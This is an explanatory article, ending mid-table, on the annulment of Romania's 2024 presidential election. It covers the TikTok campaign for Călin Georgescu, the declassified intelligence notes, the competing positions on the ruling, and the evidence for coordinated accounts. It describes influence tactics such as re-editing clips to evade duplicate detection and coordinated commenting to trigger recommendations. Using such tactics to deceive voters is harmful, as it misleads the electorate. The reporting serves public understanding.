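# Romania's annulled 2024 presidential election and its lessons for AI-enabled influence operations

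## What happened between the 2024 vote and the 2025 re-run

Romanians voted in the first round of a presidential election on 24 November 2024. On 6 December, two days before the run-off and while Romanians abroad were already voting in it, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. The Court acted after President Klaus Iohannis published secret notes from the country's intelligence services about the online campaign for Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had unexpectedly won the first round. Romania restarted the whole process and voted again in May 2025.

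Two years after the annulment, the official account is still unfinished. The current president, Nicușor Dan, has promised a report. In late November 2026 he said that Russian influence was not the reason for the annulment. He then clarified that the decision was not based directly on Russian interference, but that this did not mean nobody had tried to interfere (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări”*). On 3 December he added that the report would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*).

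### How Romania elects a president

Romania divides executive power between a prime minister, who leads the government, and a president, who nominates the prime minister, commands the armed forces and represents the country abroad. The president also chairs the Supreme Council of National Defence, where the heads of the main security bodies meet. Voters elect the president directly for a five-year term, and nobody may serve more than two terms. Iohannis's second term was due to expire on 21 December 2024.

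The election has two rounds, and winning in the first is very hard. Article 81 of the constitution requires a majority of all registered voters, not just of those who vote (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *Constitution of Romania*, English text). *Romania Repeat Presidential Election 4 and 18 May 2025* (2025), the final report of ODIHR, the election observers of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, lists some 19 million registered voters in 2025. An outright win would take about nine and a half million votes, roughly as many as all the candidates together received in November 2024. In practice the first round picks two finalists, who meet two weeks later, and whoever gets more votes wins. When many candidates split the vote, a fifth of it can be enough to reach the run-off.

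A temporary Central Electoral Bureau, made up of judges, officials and party nominees, registers the candidates and rules on most complaints. The Permanent Electoral Authority manages logistics and campaign finance. The Constitutional Court sits above both, and its nine judges oversee the procedure and confirm the result. The Court had already intervened once in this election, in October 2024, when it excluded Diana Șoșoacă, a far-right candidate, because of her public statements and conduct.

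The government had set the two rounds for 24 November and 8 December, with a parliamentary election between them on 1 December.

### The first round

Marcel Ciolacu, the prime minister and leader of the Social Democratic Party (PSD), was one of the favourites before the vote. His main rivals included Elena Lasconi, a former journalist and small-town mayor who led the centre-right Save Romania Union (USR), and George Simion, who led the nationalist Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR).

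Few people were paying attention to Georgescu. Born in 1962 and trained as an agronomist, he had once belonged to AUR but now had no party's backing. He criticised NATO and the EU, admired Vladimir Putin and had praised Romania's fascist movement of the Second World War. He took no part in the television debates and declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. His audience was on TikTok, the Chinese-owned short-video app, which about 9 million of Romania's 19 million inhabitants use. According to DW's *Did TikTok influence Romania's presidential election?* (2024), his account had more than 520,000 followers by early December and showed him doing judo and riding horses as well as attacking the political establishment.

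Georgescu rose late and fast in the polls. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), one of the documents that Iohannis later published, lists him below 1% at the turn of November, at 6.2% in polls of 15 to 20 November, and at 10.6% on 20 and 21 November.

On 20 November the Central Electoral Bureau ordered the removal of online material promoting Georgescu that lacked the legally required campaign code. TikTok confirmed two days later that it had blocked the posts for users in Romania. The domestic intelligence service reported that Romanians could still see such content on election day.

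When the polls closed on 24 November, an exit poll reported in Radio Moldova's *EXIT-POLL presidential elections in Romania* (2024) showed Ciolacu and Lasconi advancing to the runoff. The pollsters had questioned only voters inside Romania, leaving out the large diaspora. By the next morning, the count had changed the order. The final figures come from the electoral authority's announcement in Agerpres' *PresidentialElection2024/AEP announces vote count completed* (2024) and, for Simion, from ODIHR.

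| Candidate | Party | Exit poll | Official count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Călin Georgescu | Independent | 16% | 22.94% |
| Elena Lasconi | USR | 18% | 19.18% |
| Marcel Ciolacu | PSD | 25% | 19.15% |
| George Simion | AUR | 15% | 13.86% |

Georgescu won more than 2.1 million votes. Lasconi beat Ciolacu by 2,740 votes for the second place in the run-off, so the Social Democrats missed a presidential run-off for the first time since the fall of communism.

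### The recount and the declassified files

Two separate proceedings now ran in parallel, the first of them about ballots. Cristian Terheș, a candidate with about 1% of the vote, complained to the Court of fraud involving the votes for Lasconi. Romania Insider's *Romania’s Constitutional Court issues unprecedented ruling to recount all votes* (2024) reports that on 28 November the judges unanimously ordered a recount of all 9.4 million ballots. Officials had recounted only part of them when the Court decided the case, according to the constitutional lawyer Bianca Selejan-Gutan in Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024). In Ruling 31, on 2 December, the Court found no evidence of fraud and validated the first round. This left the run-off between Georgescu and Lasconi set for 8 December.

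The second proceeding concerned the campaign and was mostly secret. Also on 28 November, Iohannis convened the defence council. In its public statement, the council referred to cyber-attacks intended to influence the election and said that one candidate had received massive exposure and preferential treatment on TikTok because the platform had not labelled him as a candidate. It did not name him, though everyone knew whom it meant. It asked the prosecutors and the electoral authorities to act urgently. The judges who validated the vote four days later relied on the recount and, Selejan-Gutan notes, did not ask to see the documents behind the statement.

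On 4 December Iohannis declassified those documents, which came from the domestic intelligence service (SRI), the foreign intelligence service, the interior ministry's internal protection directorate and the special telecommunications service. The SRI's note described a coordinated promotion of Georgescu on TikTok, involving a network of some 25,000 accounts, paid influencers and large payments from a private backer. The Prosecutor General opened an investigation. TikTok rejected the accusations and said it had found no sign of covert domestic or foreign interference.

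On 5 December the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered TikTok to preserve all files relating to the Romanian vote. The Commission supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires them to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections. Meanwhile, the Constitutional Court was receiving complaints based on the new documents. That evening it announced that the deadline for challenging the first round had passed and that it would look at the complaints after the run-off.

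### Five terms

Officials, journalists and researchers describe what was in the files with a handful of terms that are easy to run together.

An *influence operation* is an organised effort to shift opinion or votes while hiding who is behind it or how it is done. A foreign government may run one, but so may a domestic party or rich individual. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, used the phrase on 6 December when she wrote of "mounting indications" of a foreign operation aimed at Romania. In a small example from the SRI's note, dozens of TikTok accounts used the logos of the SRI and its anti-terrorist brigade. Some comments on their videos supported Georgescu, which could lead a viewer to think that the security services backed him.

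*Coordinated inauthentic behaviour* means that accounts act together while misleading people about who runs them or why. One person commenting under fifty invented names fits the definition, but supporters who openly agree to post the same hashtag do not, because they deceive nobody. After the 2025 vote, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported that it had removed 660 accounts aimed at Romania for this behaviour. Their operators had spent about $177,000 on advertising. Some cases are harder to classify. A channel for Georgescu's supporters on the messaging app Telegram handed out videos and told subscribers which hashtags and emoji to add, but people who came across the posts on TikTok did not see those instructions.

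A *recommendation algorithm* is the software that chooses which posts each user sees. On TikTok it fills the For You feed, the app's main stream of videos, which can come mostly from accounts the user doesn't follow. It favours posts that hold attention and draw reactions. TikTok might show a clip of Georgescu on a horse to someone who has never heard of him but often watches riding videos to the end, and if enough people like the clip or argue in the comments, it may show it to many more. Campaigners therefore have a reason to study the algorithm. The Telegram channel also explained how to re-record and alter a video so that TikTok would treat the copy as original.

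*Undisclosed political advertising* is paid promotion of a candidate without a label showing that it is paid or political. Romanian law requires campaign material to carry a code identifying the person who handles the campaign's money. If an influencer is paid to describe a good president, adds a hashtag associated with one candidate and leaves off the code, the advertisement looks like a personal opinion. According to the SRI, a South African company emailed Romanian influencers offering €1,000 for a single video.

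*Synthetic content* is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered, such as a recording in which a candidate's cloned voice announces their withdrawal from the race, or a comment that a language model writes for a fake account. ODIHR's observers found AI-generated content in the 2025 campaign, often spread by influencers and amplified by partisan news sites. Synthetic content is not necessarily deceptive, since a party can publish an AI-made cartoon and label it as such. An influence operation can also be run without AI.

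### The annulment

Voting in the run-off began abroad at 1 a.m. Romanian time on Friday 6 December, when the first polling station opened in New Zealand. By nine o'clock, 3,352 votes had been recorded from abroad, nearly all by post (Lupășteanu, 2024, *Presidential election 2024/AEP*). That day, 951 polling stations opened outside the country (Jersey Evening Post, 2024).

The judges met the same day, although they had said the evening before that they would wait. They left the complaints aside and acted on their own initiative, under their general power to oversee the election of the president. In the Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), known in English as Ruling 32, they unanimously annulled the entire electoral process, citing the manipulation of voters through social media and undeclared campaign money. The decision cancelled the first round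 and the run-off votes already cast. The whole election had to start again, including the registration of candidates, and Iohannis was to stay in office until a newly elected president was sworn in.

Polling stations abroad stayed open for about three more hours. More than 53,000 people had voted there by the time they closed, according to Nigai, a reporter for the Moldovan outlet Moldova 1. The Central Electoral Bureau then ordered all voting to stop and unused ballot papers to be cancelled. In a televised statement, Iohannis said that a foreign state "with interests contrary to Romania's" had supported the candidate's campaign. The Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to comment on the declassified files and later opened a formal investigation of the company.

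### The re-run

On 8 January 2025 the government set the new election for 4 and 18 May. Iohannis resigned in February under pressure from members of parliament who wanted to remove him, and Ilie Bolojan, the president of the Senate, took over as acting president.

Georgescu tried to run again. On 26 February prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into him on suspicion of offences including illegal campaign financing and incitement against the constitutional order. In March the Central Electoral Bureau rejected his candidacy, citing Ruling 32, and the Court upheld the rejection. Simion then entered the race, backed by the nationalist parties that had supported Georgescu, and finished first on 4 May. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, ran as an independent and beat him in the run-off on 18 May 2025 with 53.6% of the vote.

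## The main positions on the annulment

The re-run gave Romania a president but did not settle whether the judges had been right to annul the first election. People hold four broad positions on that question, and these do not follow party lines. Lasconi, who would have faced Georgescu in the run-off, condemns the ruling about as harshly as Georgescu's supporters do, and some critics of the judges' evidence are as suspicious of Georgescu's campaign as the judges were.

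### The vote was too distorted to stand

All nine judges voted to annul the election in December 2024, and the Presidency defends the ruling today. Both hold that a fair election takes more than an honest count. The Presidency argues that Article 2 of the constitution makes fair elections a condition of the people's sovereignty, so the result of an unfair contest lacks the voters' authority even if the votes are counted correctly. Defenders of the ruling can accept that the recount found no fraud, because they object to what happened before anyone voted.

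Romanian candidates must follow the same rules on labelling and spending, so that voters can recognise advertisements and the authorities can compare campaigns' finances. Defenders of the ruling say that Georgescu's promoters broke those rules. They argue that paid videos supporting him looked like the opinions of ordinary users, while his rivals' advertisements were labelled, and that TikTok's recommendation algorithm increased this advantage by showing the videos to more and more users. On this account, many voters made up their minds without knowing that they were watching a campaign, although nobody interfered with the voting itself.

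Nobody has established how many votes the influence campaign moved. In a statement of 24 November 2026, the Presidency said the Court only had to establish that the process was significantly distorted, not how many votes changed (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*). The Presidency also regards the effect as evident, since a candidate who had polled at 3% two weeks before the election won the first round with 23%.

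Defenders of the ruling also argue that the judges could only have acted in time on incomplete evidence. The judges had the declassified files for two days, and the run-off was two days away, while a full investigation could take years. If the judges had waited for one, Romania might have sworn in a president for five years and learned afterwards that his campaign had been illegal.

In early November 2026, Simina Tănăsescu, the Court's current president, said the ruling had drawn the world's attention to the risks of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, according to Ilie (2026) in *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*.

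### The evidence and the procedure were too weak

Many constitutional lawyers accept that something was wrong with the campaign but still reject the annulment. Cancelling a national election is about the most drastic thing a court can do, so they expect the strongest evidence and the most careful procedure, and they think the judges had neither. The declassified files were intelligence notes untested in court, and Georgescu had no proper opportunity to answer them. The judges also reversed their decision to validate the first round within four days of making it.

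Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Court, called the annulment a black stain on the Court's history in a HotNews interview on the second anniversary (Novacovici and Hera (2026), *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*). Lawyers who share his concern also worry that if secret-service notes and a short deliberation are enough to cancel one election, a future government with pliable judges could use the same method against an opponent who has done nothing wrong.

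*Câteva ipoteze privind anularea alegerilor din 2024* (Manolache, 2026), a commentary in the newspaper Cotidianul, presents a version of this position based more on evidence than on law. It grants that the Presidency may be perfectly right about the distortion, and argues that Georgescu's rise is very hard to explain sociologically and that his campaign is legally more than suspect. But it objects that the Presidency has never explained how the alleged deception worked or whether anyone has measured it. Foreign analyses leave the same gap. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, found that the followers and views of Georgescu's TikTok account tripled during the campaign, and that a network of accounts and many influencers promoted him. It did not say who had organised this or whether it could have changed the result.

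Manolache sees no point in the Court's recount, because nobody alleged fraud in the polling booth. Manolache thinks the judges should instead have asked specialists in the sociology of communication to study the campaign, at least for the judges' own information. Those specialists would have told them that the problem is difficult. In the classic theory of voting, most people choose a party or candidate months in advance, and advertising mainly reaches a fairly small group who are still undecided near the end. Researchers still disagree about how much campaigns influence even that group. They have similar doubts about the effect of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used psychological profiles and narrowly targeted advertising in the 2016 American election, although it plainly intended to manipulate voters.

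The commentary suggests that a poorly informed voter who spends all their time on TikTok might think the candidate who dominates it is the only one running, especially as the two governing parties, the Social Democrats and the National Liberals, spent much of their money on television. Manolache wants somebody to test this hypothesis. Until then, the commentary warns, Romanians cannot rule out that the political establishment carried out a large manipulation of its own.

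### The annulment was a political act

AUR, Georgescu and their supporters make that accusation outright. They point out that the judges moved quickly once Iohannis released the intelligence notes, and that neither finalist in the cancelled run-off came from the governing coalition. AUR concludes that the people in power cancelled a result they disliked and found a justification afterwards.

In November 2026 AUR published a long report on the annulment that named whom it suspects. *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor* (Cristescu, 2026) contains extracts from the report's final part, which describes several separate interests that happened to coincide. The Social Democrats and the National Liberals had each spent tens of millions of lei of public subsidies on press and propaganda in 2024 (ten million lei is roughly two million euros). Marcel Ciolacu was out of the race, and support for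 the National Liberal candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, had collapsed. According to AUR, defeat threatened the advertising firms, consultants and television contracts around the two parties, as well as the parties' leaders, who would have had to explain where the money went, so they all had an interest in changing the subject.

AUR attributes a different motive to Brussels, arguing that Georgescu's views on Russia and Ukraine would have made him an awkward partner in a union where a member state can veto some decisions. In its report, AUR also accuses the Biden administration and says that USR, Lasconi's own party at the time, helped spread the accusation of Russian interference. It describes that accusation as a "common language" for all these interests. On AUR's account, each actor could pursue its own advantage and still support the same outcome, so the party does not need to prove a single conspiracy.

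Georgescu still demands that the cancelled second round be held, and AUR links his legal troubles to the annulment. When Georgescu left custody for house arrest in November 2026, George Simion called him a political prisoner.

Lasconi shares the verdict, though she is a pro-European who hoped to beat Georgescu at the polls. She lost her own place in the run-off when the judges cancelled it. On the second anniversary of the first round, she said that "the system" had thrown the voters' ballots to the ground (Coșlea (2026), in *Elena Lasconi, atac la Nicușor Dan*). On 6 December 2026 she wrote on Facebook that darkness had lain over democracy and the country for two years (Dobran (2026), in *Elena Lasconi, la doi ani de la anularea alegerilor*). She fits this position only in part, because she is angry at the state for cancelling the vote and can be so without believing that Georgescu's campaign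 was clean.

The best-known foreign critic is the US vice president, JD Vance. In his speech to the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, he said that Romania had cancelled the results on the "flimsy suspicions" of an intelligence agency and under enormous pressure from its neighbours. He agreed that it was wrong for Russia to buy social media advertising to influence elections, but said that if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign advertising could destroy a democracy, it had not been very strong to begin with. Someone who accepts this argument can believe everything in the declassified files and still oppose the annulment.

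### The failure came before the courtroom

A fourth group of critics thinks the debate should start earlier than the judges' decision. In their view, by 6 December the Court could only let a compromised election continue or cancel more than nine million votes, and both options were bad. Romania faced that choice because those responsible for enforcing the rules had not done so in time or had lacked the means.

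The rules already existed in Romanian campaign law and the DSA, but the Central Electoral Bureau acted against unmarked videos only four days before the vote, too late to clear them all. Georgescu declared zero spending, which raised the question of who was paying for his promotion. The authorities did not resolve that question before people voted, and they may still not have resolved it.

If TikTok had labelled Georgescu as a candidate in October and checked its influencers for hidden payments, and the electoral authority had asked for receipts, he might have campaigned openly and still won, been fined, or fallen back to marginal support. In any of these cases, voters would have known they were seeing campaign material, and nobody would have had to annul the election.

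No party has made this its main argument. It appeals most to people who work on platform regulation and campaign finance, and the European Commission is the institution that comes closest to it. The Commission has no say over whether a Romanian election is valid, and its investigation of TikTok concerns the company's duties. People who hold this view may think the annulment right or wrong, and may find allies on both sides of the November dispute. The Presidency has conceded that Romanian law was unprepared in 2024 for the situation the Court faced, while the AUR deputy Ștefăniță Avrămescu argues that the parties then in government cannot put all the responsibility on the judges. If nothing changes, he said, it could happen again (Dima and Tudor (2026), in *Raport AUR privind anularea alegerilor*).

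### The exchange of November 2026

Nicușor Dan promised his report during the May 2025 campaign. He has said he would publish it after the Prosecutor General's investigation and, more recently, that the political crisis following the dismissal of Ilie Bolojan's government had forced him to postpone it. The report's scope has also grown, and by August 2026 it was to cover two decades of Russian hybrid action (hostile measures short of open war) against Romania and Europe (Popescu and Vochin (2026), in *Surpriză de la Nicușor Dan*).

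AUR used the delay to publish its report first. On 23 November 2026 Simion and the deputy Laura Gherasim presented a document of more than 430 pages, whose Romanian title translates as "How the vote of 9.4 million citizens was annulled". Gherasim chairs the committee of the Chamber of Deputies that investigates abuses and corruption, so AUR calls the document a parliamentary report, while the Presidency and most of the press treat it as the party's. It covers the Court, the intelligence services, the defence council, the TikTok campaign and the role of the European Commission. Avrămescu acknowledged that it was prepared without access to classified information or full investigative powers. It draws on official documents, the declassified files, answers from state institutions and the Court's case law. In *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor*, a critical opinion piece, the journalist Cătălin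 Tolontan (2026) pointed out that some of the information the AUR report cites most often comes from press investigations.

In the legal part of the report, AUR says that the Court had no power to annul the whole electoral process and no right to take up the matter on its own initiative. It also says that Ruling 32 contradicts the ruling that had validated the first round, that the judges lacked evidence, and that the procedure denied the people concerned a proper defence.

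The Presidency answered the next day in eight points, and opened by saying that the report brought "no new arguments" to the legal debate. It then restated the three grounds of the ruling:

- Digital technologies, including social media algorithms, were used without transparency and with hidden funding, which gave one candidate a substantial advantage in online exposure.
- Electoral advertising without the legally required labels also gave one candidate such an advantage.
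- One candidate flagrantly broke the campaign finance rules by declaring no spending despite his heavy media exposure.

The Presidency based the Court's power to annul the election on Article 146(f) of the constitution, which puts the judges in charge of overseeing presidential elections. It argued that this power would be meaningless without a full check of fairness. AUR relies on Article 52 of the presidential election law, which describes how candidates and parties can ask for an annulment. The Presidency replied that the article only regulates requests from competitors and cannot limit the Court's constitutional powers. Crangasu (2026) quotes both answers in *Administrația Prezidențială reacționează la raportul AUR privind anularea alegerilor*.

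The Presidency conceded more on other points. It acknowledged that the Court's evidence was incomplete when it ruled, because there had been no time for a thorough verification, but said that later checks had confirmed the indications on which the judges relied. *Administrația Prezidențială răspunde raportului AUR privind anularea alegerilor din 2024* (Pușcaș, 2026) reports that the Presidency also admitted that electoral law had gaps in how it guaranteed the right to a defence. While AUR treats the Russian accusation as the pretext for the annulment, the Presidency stressed that the ruling did not rest on foreign interference, so on its reading Ruling 32 would stand even if no foreign state had been involved.

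AUR answered within hours. Gherasim's reply, published as AUR's *Comunicat de presă* (2026), says that the Presidency had confirmed her conclusions. The Court had annulled the election, she wrote, without evidence of a fraud that could change the order of the candidates for the run-off, which is the test for annulment in Article 52. She also accused the Presidency of confusing the Court's reasons for the annulment with whether it had the legal power to annul. Gherasim added that this would be her first and last reply to anyone who disputed the report without legal arguments or documents.

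In its second release that afternoon, AUR quoted Gheorghe Piperea, a member of the European Parliament, as calling the annulment an arbitrary act that denied representative democracy. He argued that nobody can defend democracy by undemocratic means, and that a decision based on incomplete evidence and incomplete law could no longer be defended.

The concession about evidence matters less if the question is whether Georgescu's campaign broke the rules, because later confirmation supports the judges. But a court normally has to justify a decision by what it knew at the time, so later confirmation will not satisfy someone who cares about procedure. Lasconi doubts that Dan will even show that the campaign broke the rules. On 25 November she predicted that his report would be an embarrassment that everyone would laugh at (Antipa (2026), in *Elena Lasconi, despre raportul promis de Nicușor Dan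 privind anularea alegerilor*).

### Where the positions part

Six questions separate these camps, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

The strength of these positions depends partly on how much of the TikTok campaign was coordinated. If thousands of accounts posed as independent supporters under common direction, the Court's view that voters were manipulated becomes more convincing, and so does the complaint that TikTok failed to notice. If most of the accounts belonged to real people who liked Georgescu, AUR can argue that the judges mistook popularity for manipulation.

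The strength of each position depends partly on who organised and paid for the campaign promoting Georgescu. Evidence that his own circle ran a hidden budget would strengthen the Court's case, since undeclared money was one of its grounds. A proven Russian role would strengthen that case politically, although the Presidency says the ruling does not depend on one. If domestic businessmen or rival parties paid, that would most strengthen the case for better campaign-finance enforcement. If nobody could trace the money by December 2024, the lawyers who think the Court ruled too early have a stronger argument, whatever investigators found later.

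If TikTok's recommendation algorithm promoted Georgescu well beyond what ordinary users' reactions would explain, that supports the Court's claim that the contest was unequal and suggests that the problem should be fixed on the platform. If the algorithm only gave viewers more of what they were already watching, that would fit AUR's account better.

If the campaign had a large effect on the result, that would support the annulment even under the strict test in Article 52, while a negligible effect would help AUR. Researchers may also be unable to determine the effect. The lawyers would then say that the judges had not proved their case, and the Presidency would say that the judges never had to measure the effect.

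Even if the judges described the facts correctly, their ruling could be unlawful if they exceeded their powers or denied Georgescu a fair procedure. That would prove the procedural critics right. AUR would cite it too, though an unlawful ruling would not prove a political plot. If Article 146(f) is as broad as the Presidency claims, the critics could object only to how the judges used a power they had.

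The strength of each position depends partly on what the annulment led to. If the re-run was fairer and voters accepted its result, defenders of the ruling can argue that the judges rescued the election. If the annulment damaged trust in elections or gave other governments an example to copy, critics can argue that it did more harm than the problem it was meant to fix. If the same hidden advertising and fake accounts returned in 2025, those who blame weak enforcement would have the strongest argument, because cancelling the vote would have left the original problem in place.

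## How much of the TikTok campaign was coordinated

Organisers coordinated part of Georgescu's promotion on TikTok. On Telegram they gave volunteers ready-made videos and told them how to post them. Somebody also paid a company to post comments from thousands of fake accounts, and some of those comments supported him. But the case became famous for a larger claim, that 25,000 accounts formed a single network working for his campaign. That number comes from one intelligence note. Most people who have repeated it took it from there, and nobody has published the evidence behind it.

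### The declassified files

The files are a few short notes. The SRI wrote two, totalling eight pages in English translation. The others came from the foreign intelligence service, the interior ministry and the special telecommunications service, which runs the main systems for counting votes. The services presented their findings to the defence council on 28 November, according to Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024), six days before Iohannis published them. The SRI must have updated its first note after that meeting, because it includes a subscriber count for 1 December.

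In that first note, the Romanian Intelligence Service presented the network's existence as fact and wrote that the campaign had "managed to ensure his victory in the first round". It named about a dozen influencers, several Telegram groups and a donor. It did not name the 25,000 accounts, show what they had posted, or explain how its analysts had found and linked them.

*Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), from the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI), is worded more cautiously. Half of it concerns more than 85,000 cyber-attacks on election computer systems. The SRI concluded from their scale and method that the attacker had the resources of a state-backed group, but added that it had no clear data on who the attacker was or what effect the attacks had. The other half covers the promotion of Georgescu and draws on what TikTok's representatives had told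 Romanian officials. The SRI wrote that a state actor had "allegedly" coordinated the accounts. Several findings in the same list do not fit a network of bots. Nobody had found bot farms (devices or software that operate many accounts automatically) on the platform, a direct link between the accounts, or any trace of shared devices.

The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* focuses on influencers. About 130 TikTok accounts had posted videos with three shared hashtags, describing what a good president would be like without naming anyone. Comments under the videos then named Georgescu, and their wording suggested to the ministry that someone had created fake accounts to post them. Yet the ministry also wrote that it had not identified an artificial amplification campaign on TikTok up to 24 November, and that views had surged into the hundreds of millions only after 25 November,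 when the first round was over. This is hard to reconcile with the SRI's account of a network that carried Georgescu to victory. The two may differ because the ministry examined how hashtags performed while the SRI examined accounts, but neither published its data.

The Romanian Foreign Intelligence Service released only an extract from a longer note. The extract, *Analysis of national security risks* (2024), describes how Russia tried to influence other elections and calls Romania a priority target. It does not mention Georgescu or the accounts that promoted him.

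### Where the figure of 25,000 comes from

The SRI wrote that the network "initially" consisted of 25,000 accounts and became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these accounts, 797 dated from 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November 2024, when, according to the SRI, the whole network became fully active.

The SRI also reported that every account had its own IP address. Analysts usually suspect a single operator when hundreds of accounts share an address, but the SRI took the absence of shared addresses as a sign of a deliberate method. The published English translation is garbled at this point, but the French agency VIGINUM understood the SRI to mean that separate addresses had made it impossible to tie the accounts together. However, 25,000 private individuals using their own phones would leave much the same trace, so the SRI needed other evidence to tell a well-hidden operation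 from a crowd of real supporters.

The 797 accounts dated to 2016 might have provided evidence of coordination, but critics noticed that TikTok did not yet exist under that name. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), a hostile reading of the files, lists the accounts among the few concrete findings and puts an exclamation mark after the date. The SRI had already replied to this objection on 5 December 2024. *PresidentialElections2024/SRI specifications regarding TikTok network* (Lupășteanu, 2024) reports its explanation that people outside China could have signed up in 2016 through services that hide a user's location. TikTok had also absorbed more than 200 million accounts from Musical.ly, a video app founded in 2014, and old accounts are often bought and sold.

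If the 797 accounts began on Musical.ly and later became TikTok accounts, that would explain their creation date but also make them less suspicious, since some could belong to people who joined as teenagers and took an interest in politics eight years later. It would be hard to find an innocent explanation for hundreds of silent accounts becoming active on the same day. The SRI asserted that this had happened but released no activity records. In any case, the 797 accounts make up only about 3% of the alleged network.

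The SRI's evidence of coordination is stronger for Telegram, where a supporters' channel called Propagator gave out videos and posting instructions. But Propagator had only 1,088 subscribers on the day of the first round, about one for every 23 of the 25,000 TikTok accounts in the alleged network. It had 5,005 a week later, so most of them joined after Georgescu was already famous. Propagator's subscribers could not have run the whole network unless many of them ran dozens of accounts each. Other Telegram groups were also promoting him, and the small number does not rule out a larger operation.

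TikTok gave Romanian officials figures of its own on 28 November, and the SRI included them in its first note. The company had looked for two patterns that matched the Telegram instructions:

- It found 1,183 accounts that used the hashtag #CG11 in all their videos. Of these, 76 existed only to promote Georgescu, and the rest belonged to real people who posted voluntarily.
- It found 83 accounts that repeated a particular string of emoji with his name. They had left 2,912 comments, 23% of which came from Georgescu's own official account.

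These are the only account figures in the files with a stated counting rule, and they are much smaller than 25,000. In its second note, the SRI reported that TikTok did not think the accounts had grown naturally and regarded the people behind them as "coordinated volunteers".

According to the investigative site VSquare, prosecutors later accused the donor, Bogdan Peșchir, of helping to finance a campaign in which more than 20,000 TikTok accounts posted over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu, or roughly a hundred per account. The number of accounts is close to the SRI's figure, but these accounts dated from 2022 and 2023 and were used to comment. It is not clear whether the prosecutors and the SRI are describing the same accounts.

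### How comments and hashtags could raise a video's visibility

VIGINUM published its analysis in February 2025. The Romanian version, *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), calls the campaign *astroturfing*, in which a few coordinated accounts post so much about a subject that they create the appearance of a mass movement. VIGINUM disclosed that for events on TikTok it relied mainly on the declassified files, TikTok's reports, observers' studies and the press. Its own technical work concerned the agencies that had approached influencers.

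The process it describes began outside TikTok, on the chat services Telegram and Discord. Organisers advised followers to edit the shared clips because TikTok keeps unaltered copies off the For You feed. They also told followers to post favourable comments about Georgescu under popular Romanian videos, especially those of other candidates, and to add certain hashtags or emoji.

VIGINUM gives these comments a central role. When many accounts mention the same name alongside the same keywords, TikTok's software can treat the activity as a new trend. It then recommends videos about the name to people who normally watch something else, so they see far more of the candidate. Coordinated accounts used the influencers' videos about an ideal president for the same purpose, filling the comments with Georgescu's name so that hundreds of people seemed to agree on him beneath a harmless appeal to vote.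 VIGINUM also noted that being over-represented online is not enough to explain why people vote for someone.

The mechanism is plausible, and people who tested or watched the platform have found evidence for parts of it. VIGINUM cites the Center for AI & Digital Humanism, a non-governmental organisation that found mass commenting under rival candidates' posts. But VIGINUM and slides published by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2025) both cite the SRI for the number of accounts, and neither confirms the figure independently.

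### What journalists and researchers found

Victoria Olari's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024), published by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), is the most detailed independent reconstruction of the volunteer effort. The lab saved much of the Propagator channel's material before its owners erased it on 6 December. The channel had opened on 15 June, more than two months before Georgescu declared his candidacy. It distributed over 1,800 photos and videos and directed members to 41 local groups, one for each county. One post assured followers that sharing two posts a day on three or four networks would take no more than half an hour. In August the channel published a 47-second video of Georgescu addressed to its members, which Olari took as a strong sign that he was working with it directly.

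This is good evidence of coordination, and anyone who joined the channel could see it. Whether the coordination was inauthentic is a separate question. Viewers on TikTok did not know that a stranger's video of Georgescu came from a shared collection. But the people who posted these videos were often sincere supporters, and parties routinely ask their members to share material. DFRLab noted that such coordination is not inherently illegal.

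Olari also looked for signs of automation in several randomly chosen videos from Georgescu's account. She found that shares and saves rose in regular pulses, sometimes with more likes but no matching rise in views, which she considered almost mechanical and unlike normal audience behavior. The pattern suggests automation, but she checked only a few videos through a commercial analytics tool and published no comparison with other candidates' videos, so it is hard to judge how unusual it was.

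Her totals are also hard to interpret. The campaign's twelve main hashtags had 1.4 billion views, and #calingeorgescu appeared in 51,700 videos. These counts cover viewers outside Romania and probably include many views from after the first round, when interest in Georgescu surged. Google recorded nearly two million searches for his name on election night alone.

Researchers who looked for individual fake accounts found dozens. Democracy Reporting International, which monitors elections and social media, writes in *Skirting the Rules* that TikTok removed 41 accounts the group had reported. When the group searched again on 3 December, it found 48 more that seemed to impersonate Georgescu or to have bought their popularity. Several had gained thousands of followers within days. Such accounts were easy to find, but the group's searches do not measure how many existed. Its researchers also saw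 many accounts with large audiences that promoted Georgescu without breaking TikTok's rules, because they did not claim to be him (Meyer-Resende and Alvarado Rincón, in *Manufactured Support*).

For an investigation by the Romanian news site Recorder, the entrepreneur Levi Elekes invented a politician and used code to produce likes and comments. One video reached a million views in an hour, and TikTok's search bar began suggesting the invented name. DFRLab found Georgescu's name suggested in the same way on Lasconi's account. The experiment showed that a small team could produce such suggestions with fake engagement, though real enthusiasm could produce them too.

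### What TikTok removed

TikTok (2024) reported removing six covert networks aimed at Romanians that year. It published the size of each network and, for most, its number of followers.

| Reported | Accounts | Followers | Run from | Promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 22 | not given | Romania | criticism of the government |
| 6 December 2024 | 78 | 1,781 | Romania | Georgescu |
| 6 December 2024 | 12 | 1,704 | Romania | Mircea Geoană, an independent candidate |
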